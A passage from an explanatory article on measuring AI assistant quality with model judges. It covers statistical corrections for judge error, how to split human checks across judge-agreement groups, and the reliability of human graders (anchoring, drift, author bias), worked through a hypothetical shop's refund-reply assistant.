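√[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*b* + *p*² × sens(1 − sens)/*g*] / (sens + spec − 1)

where *n* is the number of replies the judge graded, and *b* and *g* are the numbers of bad and good replies in the human sample. With *n* = 2,000, *b* = 40 and *g* = 160, the 95% margin is about 8.3 points either way.

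The person's 200 grades alone give a pass rate of 80% with a margin of error of 5.5 points, so the shop would have done better to ignore the judge.

Having the person grade a different mix of replies would help a little. By Lee and colleagues' rule, the best sample of 200 would include about 73 bad replies rather than 40, and the margin would fall to about 7.6 points. But nobody knows which replies are bad until someone has graded them.

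Lee and colleagues tested the correction by estimating how often each of six models won on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. They used a tenth of the votes to measure the judge's accuracy and the rest to check the corrected estimates. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time. However, those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

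### When the correction does more harm than good

The correction's denominator is 0.55 for the shop's judge, so when the true pass rate rises by ten points, the judge's score rises by only 5.5. Dividing by 0.55 restores the full ten points, but it also makes every chance error in the score 1.8 times as large. Errors in the measured specificity also change the corrected pass rate, and the shop measured specificity on only 40 bad replies. If the true specificity were 50%, the corrected pass rate would be 73.3%, and if it were 70%, the rate would be 81.5%.

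When a judge passes nearly everything, the denominator in the correction formula is close to zero. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 10%, the denominator is 0.05. If 78% of replies are good, this judge passes 93.9% of them all. If its score were one percentage point higher by chance, the corrected rate would be 98%, and if it were two points higher, the corrected rate would be 118%. When the denominator is exactly zero, the judge passes good and bad replies equally often, so its score contains no information about the true rate.

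Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited outputs for free. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half of the outputs are good, and at least 89% when 80% are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much weaker GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot replies, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

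Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked whether people should check outputs directly or measure a judge's error rates. Eight models answered up to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, and each model judged the other seven's answers. Measuring the judge took fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers in only six of the 56 pairs. The advantage was largest when GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. Direct checking needed 1.45 times as many labels for that pair. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, measuring the judge didn't take fewer labels for any pair.

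A judge's high accuracy did not guarantee that it would reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

The calculation favored the judges because it treated their work as free and assumed that people could label correct and incorrect answers in the ideal proportions. When Choi and colleagues added the cost of running the judge, the best pair saved money only if a human label cost more than about $0.09. For another of the six pairs, the break-even price was $21.55.

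These comparisons concern only the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. The same human labels can be used more efficiently.

### Adding the average gap

The shop can measure the judge's average error directly and subtract it. In the sample of 200, the person passed 80% and the judge passed 84%, so the average gap, human minus judge, is −4 points. Adding this to the judge's 83% on the 2,000 replies gives 79%:

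estimated pass rate = judge's pass rate on all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

This method, the difference estimator, is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 to combine many model predictions with a few reliable labels. The result is one point below the person's 80% because the judge passed 84% of the sample but only 83% of the 2,000, which suggests the sample was slightly easier than usual.

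A noisy judge can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore takes a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the difference estimator when the judge's verdicts track the person's closely. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to about zero and only the human labels count. The best weight for the shop is about 0.6:

| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin |
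|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | 78.2% | ±8.3 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 80.0% | ±5.5 points |
| Difference estimator | 79.0% | ±5.0 points |
| Weighted difference estimator | 79.4% | ±4.5 points |

All four estimates are consistent. The first method has the widest margin because it uses the human sample only to measure the judge's error rates and leaves out the direct evidence that the person passed 80% of a random sample.

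### When the outputs change

If the shop reuses its 200 labels for a new version of the assistant, the two methods rely on different assumptions. The sensitivity–specificity correction assumes that the judge still passes the same share of good replies and fails the same share of bad ones. The difference estimator assumes that the average gap between the person's grades and the judge's has stayed the same.

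The gap can change even if the judge treats good and bad replies exactly as before. A lenient judge makes most of its mistakes on bad replies, so it makes fewer of them when there are fewer bad replies. Suppose the new version raises the true pass rate from about 80% to 90%:

| | Judge passes | Correction with old error rates | Difference estimator with old gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's error rates stay the same | 89.5% | 90.0% | 85.5% |
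| Specificity falls from 60% to 40% | 91.5% | 93.6% | 87.5% |

In the first row, the correction is exactly right and the difference estimator is 4.5 points too low. For this reason, Lee and colleagues prefer the correction when the labelled outputs and the new ones may differ in quality. In the second row, the remaining bad replies are harder to spot, and both methods are wrong.

The problem in the second row can occur in practice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. With Mistral Large as the judge, the denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval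 for that last figure ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so it appeared to rule out the correct ranking.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, with labels from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but still overestimated the lead at 14.9 points. Its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, did not include the true difference.

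Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and denominator for each system, with margins of error, and making a weaker claim when the denominator is low or differs between systems. Using one correction for both systems can still mislead when their denominators don't clearly differ. This happened on mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

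This is another reason for a person to grade a fresh random sample from each version. The sample measures the current gap between the judge's grades and the person's, so the difference estimator is unbiased however the judge behaves, although a poor judge widens the margin of error.

### How many labels a judge saves

Without a judge, the number of human labels needed for a given margin is about

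*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 / margin)²

If about 80% of replies are good, estimating that share with a margin of error of five percentage points requires 246 labels. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed, so a margin of 2.5 points requires 983.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how many of these labels a judge can replace. In this two-stage design, the judge grades all *N* outputs and people grade a random subset. The number of human labels depends on *R*², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. It is 0 when the judge's verdicts are no help in predicting the human ones and 1 when they predict them perfectly. If human grading alone would take *n*\* labels, Kim's formula, rearranged, gives

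*n* = (1 − *R*²) / (1/*n*\* − *R*²/*N*)

In Kim's example, *R*² is 0.70 and the judge grades 2,000 outputs, so combining its grades with 65 human labels gives an estimate as precise as 200 human labels would alone. If the judge grades only 400 outputs, people have to label about 92 to get the same precision.

The shop's judge is much less useful. It agrees with the person on 88% of replies, but much of that agreement is due to chance, and *R*² is only 0.36. Using it would reduce the number of human labels the shop needs for its five-point margin from 246 to 165. To reach an *R*² of about 0.70 with the same share of good replies, a judge would need sensitivity of roughly 97% and specificity of roughly 87%.

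Having the judge grade more replies soon does little to reduce the number of human labels needed. However many replies it grades, that number can't fall below *n*\* × (1 − *R*²), which is 157 for the shop. With 2,000 replies, the number needed is already close to 157.

The formula also needs a value for *R*² before the main study, usually from a small pilot. If the pilot suggests 0.70 but the true value is 0.50, Kim's 65 labels will give only as much precision as about 126 labels used alone. Kim therefore advises planning with a deliberately low value. The paper derives its savings from theory and does not test them on real grading, but the same formula applies to PPI++ when the weight is well chosen.

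### Why a weak judge can at best halve the work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed. More judge verdicts or a better unbiased correction can't raise this limit.

The proof first shows that when people label a random sample, no unbiased method can make each label worth more than 1/(1 − *R*²) labels. The weighted difference estimator reaches this limit as the number of judged outputs grows. The proof then shows that *R*² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's rate of correct verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own rate of good outputs, so in that case each human label is worth at most two.

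An invented example shows why. A model gives 950 good answers out of 1,000, and a judge makes 50 mistakes in grading them, so both are right 95% of the time. If all 50 mistakes are false passes, the judge has passed every answer and is no help. In the most favourable case, all 50 are false fails, so the judge fails 100 answers, of which only half are bad. *R*² is then 0.47, and each human label is as informative as 1.9 labels would be without the judge.

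The theorem covers pass-or-fail verdicts and uniform random samples. Dorner and colleagues found the same limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, provided its accuracy meets a similar condition. Comparing the judge's accuracy with the model's makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. In their main example, the judge answers the same question itself and fails any answer that differs from its own.

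Judging an answer can be much easier than producing one. The shop's judge has the refund policy in front of it, and someone can confirm that a web page's button works without being able to build the page. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the theoretical limit on how much each human label is worth rises from two to four, though the actual gain may be smaller. The shop's judge is right 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the assistant, and each human label there is worth at most about 1.6.

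Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings in labels on real benchmarks. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, each label was worth more than two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using probabilities instead of verdicts raised the value for one more pair to slightly above two. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged chatbot replies, the value stayed below two for every model. These models are now old, but the limit still applies to a stronger judge if the model it grades has improved as much.

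That makes the newest models the hardest to grade cheaply. A weak judge can even rank them backwards. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. One model gets the same 84 right plus four more, and a better model gets them right plus eight more. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, the first model scores 96 and the better one scores 92, because a model loses a point for each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

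### Stopping when the answer is clear

These margins assume that the shop decides before it starts how many replies to check. Someone may instead look at the results every day and stop as soon as the interval clears a target. If the true pass rate is exactly 80% and the shop calculates an ordinary 95% interval after each of five equal batches, there is about a 14% chance that at least one interval will exclude 80%. If the shop stops at the first such interval, it will report a difference that doesn't exist.

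Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a method for this situation, AAELI, in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. It produces a new interval after each output, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. The shop can therefore look at the results as often as it likes and stop once the interval is precise enough.

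AAELI also decides which outputs people should check. Several judges score every output as it arrives. At first, AAELI sends outputs to people at a constant rate. Once it has at least 30 human labels, it uses them to estimate how uncertain the human verdict is for each new output, and it is more likely to send the more uncertain ones to people. Every output has some chance of being checked. To keep the estimate unbiased, a checked output that had a one-in-ten chance of being selected counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be selected.

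The intervals come from imaginary bets. For each possible pass rate, the software keeps an account for a gambler who bets against that rate. If the rate is correct, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its opening stake. When an account does reach that level, the software rules out its rate, and the interval covers the rates that remain.

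Gao and colleagues tested AAELI on three collections that already had human labels. They counted how many labels it needed for an interval ten points wide, or roughly five points either way:

| What they estimated | Labels with AAELI | Labels with the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| How often a DeepSeek model agrees with Chatbot Arena users | 870 | 1,100 |
| The average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 |
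| The share of news headlines that are misinformation | 616 | 742 |

The competing methods also allow continuous checking, which requires more labels for the same precision. The DeepSeek model agreed with users about 62% of the time. At that rate, about 360 randomly chosen labels, with no judge, would give an ordinary interval of the same width, provided that the researchers fixed the number in advance and looked once. A fixed sample is better for a team that can wait for all the labels, while AAELI suits a team that has to watch results as they arrive and may need to stop early.

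Its guarantee also holds only if the outputs keep coming from the same population and the human labels are correct. It therefore can't give one reliable rate for replies from before and after a change to the assistant, so the shop would have to start a new sequence for each version.

### Dividing 440 checks

With two judges, the shop also has to decide how to divide its checks among the groups. In the earlier example, with 1,500 double passes, 260 double fails and 240 disagreements, people read 440 replies. The margin depends on how the shop chooses them:

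| How the shop chooses 440 replies | Double passes | Double fails | Disagreements | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample, ignoring the judges | about 330 | about 57 | about 53 | ±3.4 points |
| Every disagreement, plus samples | 150 | 50 | 240 | ±2.9 points |
| The same share of each group | 330 | 57 | 53 | ±2.4 points |
| Most efficient split | 283 | 62 | 95 | ±2.3 points |

The first and third rows contain about the same replies, but the third has a narrower margin because the shop weights each group by its known size, as before. A plain random sample might by chance include too many disagreements, which would lower the estimate. The weighting removes this source of error.

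For the most efficient split, the number of checks in each group is proportional to

group size × √(share good × share bad)

This rule, known as Neyman allocation, assigns more checks to large groups and to groups with a more even mix of good and bad replies. About 6% of the double passes are bad, 10% of the double fails are good and roughly half of the disagreements are good. The formula gives 1,500 × 0.237 = 356 for the double passes, 260 × 0.30 = 78 for the double fails and 240 × 0.50 = 120 for the disagreements. Scaling these down to a total of 440 gives 283, 62 and 95 checks. A plain random sample that ignored the judges would need about 780 checks for the same margin.

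The shop still checks disagreements at the highest rate, 40%, compared with 19% for the double passes. But checking all 240 disagreements would use more than half of the budget on 12% of the replies and leave too few checks for the double passes, where a small error rate affects many more replies.

If the shop wants to correct individual grades, though, it should read every reply the judges disagreed on. Nearly half of those replies are bad, compared with about one in 17 of the double passes, which are the replies both judges passed. Reading all 240 disagreements and 150 double passes turned up 119 bad replies that at least one judge had passed. The most efficient split would find about 60 and leave 145 disagreements with no final grade. A shop that plans to write to every customer who got a wrong answer would prefer to read every disagreement, while one that only has to decide whether the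 new version is better than the old one would prefer the efficient split for its narrower margin of error.

In a simulation with three judges, Gao and colleagues found that choosing outputs by how much the judges disagreed took markedly more human labels than checking at random. AAELI's rule took 10% fewer than random checking. The two rules differ because judges can disagree about an output even when people's verdict on it is predictable, and can agree when it isn't. The researchers built the outputs themselves, so the gap may be a different size with real outputs. In the riddle study described earlier, judges did tend to disagree where people disagreed.

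The most efficient split depends on error rates that the shop doesn't know until people check the outputs. It can estimate them from the previous version or a small pilot, or it can instead check the same share of each group, which adds only about a tenth of a point to the error. Choi and colleagues got a similar result when they simulated checks of GPT-5.5's answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.46 points with the same share checked in each group and 2.41 with the best possible split. Checking the same number from each group nearly doubled the error, to 4.56 points, because most answers fell into a few large groups.

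Kim's calculations also suggest that avoiding a bad split matters more than finding the best one. In one example, the judge predicts human grades well for 500 outputs (*R*² = 0.8) and poorly for another 500 (*R*² = 0.3). To reach the same precision, people need to grade 94 outputs if they concentrate on the second group, but 195 if they grade 150 from the first and 45 from the second. In the cases Kim tried, the best split saved at most 12.9% of the human grades needed when sampling both groups at the same rate.

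## How reliable the human check is

The corrections in the last section all assume that the person's verdict is correct. If a person wrongly passes a bad reply, the correction counts the reply as good and any judge that failed it as wrong. The margin of error does not account for such mistakes, because it covers only the uncertainty from randomly choosing which replies the person reads.

### Seeing the judge's verdict first

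The quickest way to collect human labels is to show people the judge's verdict and ask whether they agree. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends this because verifying a judgment takes less time than making one. The danger is that people may anchor on the verdict, staying close to the first answer they see.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured anchoring in an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers read 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Some workers saw GPT-4's suggested themes and others saw none. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

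Without suggestions, the workers' majority vote matched 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, it matched 81 to 87%, even when workers were told on screen that the suggestions came from AI. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses themes or adds wrong ones, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so the rise came entirely from changes in the answer key. In that key, the number of quotes labeled with the theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 to 19.

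The experiment shows that a judge shouldn't help write the answer key for its own test, but it doesn't show which key was better, because many of the quotes had more than one defensible label. The suggestions also didn't save time. Workers who saw them spent 66 to 91 seconds on a quote, compared with 54 for those who didn't, though they probably spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

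Other studies are less discouraging. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) cites work in which a model's hints sped up legal labelling. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found that assistance saved a little time, but people followed the guidelines slightly less fully. Experts may also anchor less than online workers, but Schroeder and colleagues did not test this.

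Even mild anchoring would distort the shop's figures. In its sample of 200, a person grading blind disagreed with the judge on 24 replies, of which the judge had wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed 8. Suppose that a person who could see the verdicts went along with half of those mistakes:

| | Blind grading | Judge's verdict in view |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge | 88% | 94% |
| Judge's measured specificity | 60% | 78% |
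| Person's pass rate on the sample | 80% | 82% |
| Corrected pass rate (difference estimator) | 79% | 81% |

The judge appears much better at catching bad replies, although it hasn't changed, and the assistant gains two points that it didn't earn.

The alternative is to grade blind and compare afterwards. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a university teacher marked 35 exam papers before seeing any of the AI's marks, and kept the two sets in separate spreadsheets until both were final. The shop can do the same without spending more time reading, since software makes the comparison.

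Verified labels are still useful for tuning. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had 20 people mark whether they agreed with an early judge's scores, and used those labels to develop the judge's prompt. It then tested the judge's validity in a separate blind study.

Hiding the verdicts doesn't fully prevent bias if the queue contains only disagreements. A reviewer who knows how the shop fills the queue also knows that one of the two judges failed each reply, and may look for a fault. If the screen shows one judge's verdict, the reviewer can work out the other's. A mediocre reply may also look good among many bad ones, and in the shop's example 110 of the 240 replies in dispute were bad.

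When software shuffles 200 agreements into the queue, the reviewer can no longer be sure that the judges disagreed about any given reply. The reviewer can still guess that the queue is harder than average, because 55% of it is disagreements. With the most efficient split from the last section, that share falls to 22%.

### Comparing a judge with a person fairly

Two people who grade blind will sometimes disagree, so it is hard to say whether a model judge is as good as a person. Researchers often compare the judge with the average or majority grade of several people but compare the people with one another, which favours the judge.

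Suppose three people each grade 80% of replies correctly and make unrelated mistakes. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, and their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time, as with the three judges described earlier. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, will agree with that majority 74% of the time. Because 74% is higher than the 68% agreement between people, the judge looks better than they do, although it is only as accurate as each of them. A fourth person of the same ability would also agree with the majority 74% of the time.

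He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this fairer test to judges from three earlier studies of software. They took each human rater out in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the others. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works on the same scale as kappa. Some of the scores concerned commit messages, the notes in which programmers explain a change to their code:

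| What people and judges rated | People with one another | Judge with the median of all raters | One person with the median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a commit message explains the reason for a change | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| The same, on the half of messages that people disputed most | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| How readable a piece of code is | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In all three studies, the judges fell below the fair baseline overall, although the first two columns of figures suggest that they beat people every time. For readability, the gap below the baseline was not statistically clear. The judge led the baseline only on the disputed messages, and chance could explain that lead.

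Choosing items because the raters disagreed guarantees that those raters will look unreliable. This affects the finding that GPT-4-turbo beat even the fair baseline by 0.43 on summaries of code to which all three raters had given different scores. To test the effect, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place. They removed one rater and picked the summaries on which the other two differed. The removed rater beat the other two by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, a bigger lead than GPT-4-turbo had on the same summaries. A lead on disputed summaries is therefore not enough to show superhuman judgment.

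More recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, showed no consistent improvement. In other fields, judges have agreed with people nearly as well as people agree with one another in fair comparisons. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour by chatbots, the judge's kappa with individual people was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between people. In *PRBench* (2025), which used detailed rubrics written by professionals, the better judges matched an expert about as well as a second expert did, with kappas near 0.6.

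A judge's kappa with a person can be close to the kappa between two people even when the judge often misses the answer both people chose. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined what models did with a claim after a user disputed it, with four possible answers. The judge's kappa with a person was 0.52, and the kappa between two people was 0.54. When the two people agreed, the judge gave the same answer only 45% of the time. This rose to 85% when the researchers reduced the question to whether the model had kept or dropped the claim.

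### Slips, vague rubrics and differences of opinion

What the shop should do about a disagreement between two people depends on its cause.

Some disagreements between graders come from oversights. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelled more than 10,000 short texts with facts about the speaker, and some missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested a vegetarian, which a model identified. The annotators had labelled the texts before seeing any model output, so the comparison revealed omissions without the model influencing their judgments. Adjudication, in which a third person settles the disagreement, works well for oversights because the correction would be uncontroversial.

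A vague rubric makes graders disagree repeatedly over the same kinds of cases. In the riddle study, agreement between native speakers had a kappa of 0.80 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.31 on which of 13 types it belonged to. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mostly to the guidelines, which did not clearly separate a "hallucinated" answer from one that named the wrong entity in the right category. Settling such cases one at a time leaves the next grader with the same doubt, so the grading team has to add a rule and regrade every reply it affects.

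A majority vote can hide differences in how annotators read the guidelines. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined for the third round and found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. A vote would overrule the newcomer nearly every time without establishing who had read the guidelines correctly. Adding more judges won't establish that either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when a model clarified a rubric without any human labels, judges agreed more with one another but no more with people.

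Sometimes both graders understand the rubric and still differ because the case is borderline. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. With the AI's help, the students' accuracy, measured against the labels in a public database, rose from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images blind and placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

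The panel wasn't an obvious authority either. Its kappa on healthy versus arthritic was 0.38 before discussion. Its grades were also higher on average than the database's, so it may simply have been stricter. The discussion followed no fixed rule, and images with identical sets of ratings could end up with different final grades.

Baltay and colleagues ran their analysis three times, once without the doubtful images, once counting them all as healthy and once counting them all as arthritic. The shop can do something similar if it keeps both graders' labels. If 10 of 200 replies remain arguable, it might report a pass rate of 77.5% with those counted as fails and 82.5% with them counted as passes. Unlike radiologists, the shop can also settle an arguable case by setting a rule. For example, the head of customer service can decide that correct but curt replies pass from then on.

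### Standards that move during grading

A single grader can also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) called one cause of this "criteria drift". They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automatic checks. A model had picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets, and each participant had up to 40 minutes to grade its outputs and decide what the checks should require.

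Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

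Shankar and colleagues describe how people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to find their criteria. The study used one short task, so it can't show whether people's standards would have settled after a few hours. The researchers doubt they would have, because the criteria depended on what the model produced, and they suggest that people may need to regrade whenever the outputs change.

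Later work has found instability over longer periods. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then repeated the work months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in every myth. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored 250 texts a second time. In the second round, two of them agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.68) than with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42). High agreement between two graders therefore doesn't prove that their standards have stayed the same, since both can change in the same way.

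Human raters can stay consistent over time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original.

Grader drift is most dangerous when the shop compares versions of its assistant. If a grader reads the old version's replies in January and the new version's in March, and has become more lenient in between, that leniency will look like an improvement in the assistant. The shop can prevent this by shuffling replies from both versions into one batch, but only if it still has the old replies.

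### Authors who check their own judge

The person who checks a model judge may also have built it. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chatbots give different advice depending on the user's name. Model judges rated how technical and how helpful the answers were. Five people then checked 198 of the answers, with three people rating each one. Four of the five had co-written the paper, so at least two of the three people rating each answer were authors. By the paper's figures, all three were authors for about 79 answers.

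The authors hadn't written the answers, but a poor result for the judges would have weakened their paper. People who design a judging scheme may also read its criteria as they meant them. The outsider agreed with the authors at least as well as the authors agreed with one another, which is reassuring, though this was only one person. The judges also agreed with the people's average score better than the people agreed with one another. Abeliuk and colleagues attributed this to averaging, the effect that He and colleagues later measured.

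Authors often serve as the human graders, probably because they are available and know the task. To test EvalGen, two of its authors graded all 184 outputs. The teacher in the exam study was its author and only human grader. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a better arrangement. The first author, three volunteers and two AI raters checked the judges, and the paper reports agreement for each group separately, so readers can see whether the author was unusually lenient.

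The shop faces the same conflict because its separate grader built the judge, writing its rubric and tuning its examples. Someone else should grade the final 200 replies used to measure the judge.

### Outputs that the grader can't assess

A human grader may lack the knowledge a task requires, even when grading blind with a clear rubric and nothing to gain. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of summaries by experts, crowd workers and model judges. On consistency, the crowd's agreement with the experts, measured by alpha, was −0.35, worse than chance, while the judge Gemma 3 reached 0.65. Gemma 3's alpha with the crowd was about −0.32, so a team using crowd workers as its reference would have rejected a fairly good judge. On fluency, neither the crowd nor the judges agreed with the experts.

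Partial training may not be enough either. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) used a specialised theory of evaluative language and found that a model was consistently more accurate than linguists in training and about as accurate as a senior researcher.

Experts also miss errors and disagree on grades. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers tested a system that answers questions about scientific papers. All of them checked its answers against the papers, but only one deliberately checked whether the full citations it supplied were correct. The others noticed wrong citations by accident, if at all. In *GTBench* (2026), experts graded graduate-level mathematical proofs, and agreement (kappa) between two of them fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when the models had used step-by-step reasoning. The experts used different thresholds for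 partial credit.

Good source material can replace some expertise. The two authors who graded answers about Korean fire-safety law had no special legal training, but they had the official answers and relevant documents, and their grades agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. Chae, Yeom and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of reliable grading, though agreement wouldn't reveal a mistake in an official answer.

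A warehouse colleague who has the policy and the order date can tell whether a refund reply gives the right deadline, but probably can't tell whether consumer law entitles someone to a refund for a faulty speaker after that deadline. The shop should let graders answer "can't tell" and send those replies to someone who can, because a forced guess would look like an ordinary verdict in the records.

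### A procedure for the shop

Suppose one person is to grade the 440 replies from the earlier example. The shop can check that person's work like this:

1. Each grader first takes a short test on replies with settled verdicts. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents, all 32 annotators had to score at least 95% on 100 items.
2. Software picks 100 of the 440 replies, at random within each group so that the weighted estimate still works, and sends them to a second grader as well. Neither grader knows which replies these are or sees any other verdict.
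3. Both graders write a one-sentence reason for each verdict, citing the rubric.
4. A third person settles the disagreements, reading each reply before the two reasons, and records whether the cause was a slip, the rubric or a difference of opinion.
5. The shop keeps the original verdicts, because after adjudication the agreement is perfect by definition.

The second grader needs five hours. If the two graders disagree on ten replies, the third person needs perhaps another hour. Suppose the third person overturns four of the first grader's 100 checked verdicts. About 4% of the other 340, or 14, would probably change too if someone checked them. If most of the overturned verdicts were passes, the pass rate is too high.

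Chrome for Developers treats a kappa below 0.61 between experts as a sign that the rubric is too vague. It is reasonable to check the written reasons when kappa is that low, but kappa also falls when bad replies are rare. Two people can make the same mistake as easily as two model judges can, so the shop should plant a few replies with known faults, such as a wrong deadline, and leave them out of the pass rate.

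To detect drift, the shop can mix 50 old replies into each new batch and compare the new verdicts on them with the original ones. If there is only one expert, Chrome for Developers suggests relabelling a random 10% blind after a week. A few changes in both directions are ordinary inconsistency. If the grader changes seven verdicts, six of them from fail to pass, the standard may have loosened, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. If eight of nine changes are in the same direction, that probability is about one in 26. The shop should then have the old version's sample regraded under the current standard before claiming that the new version is better.
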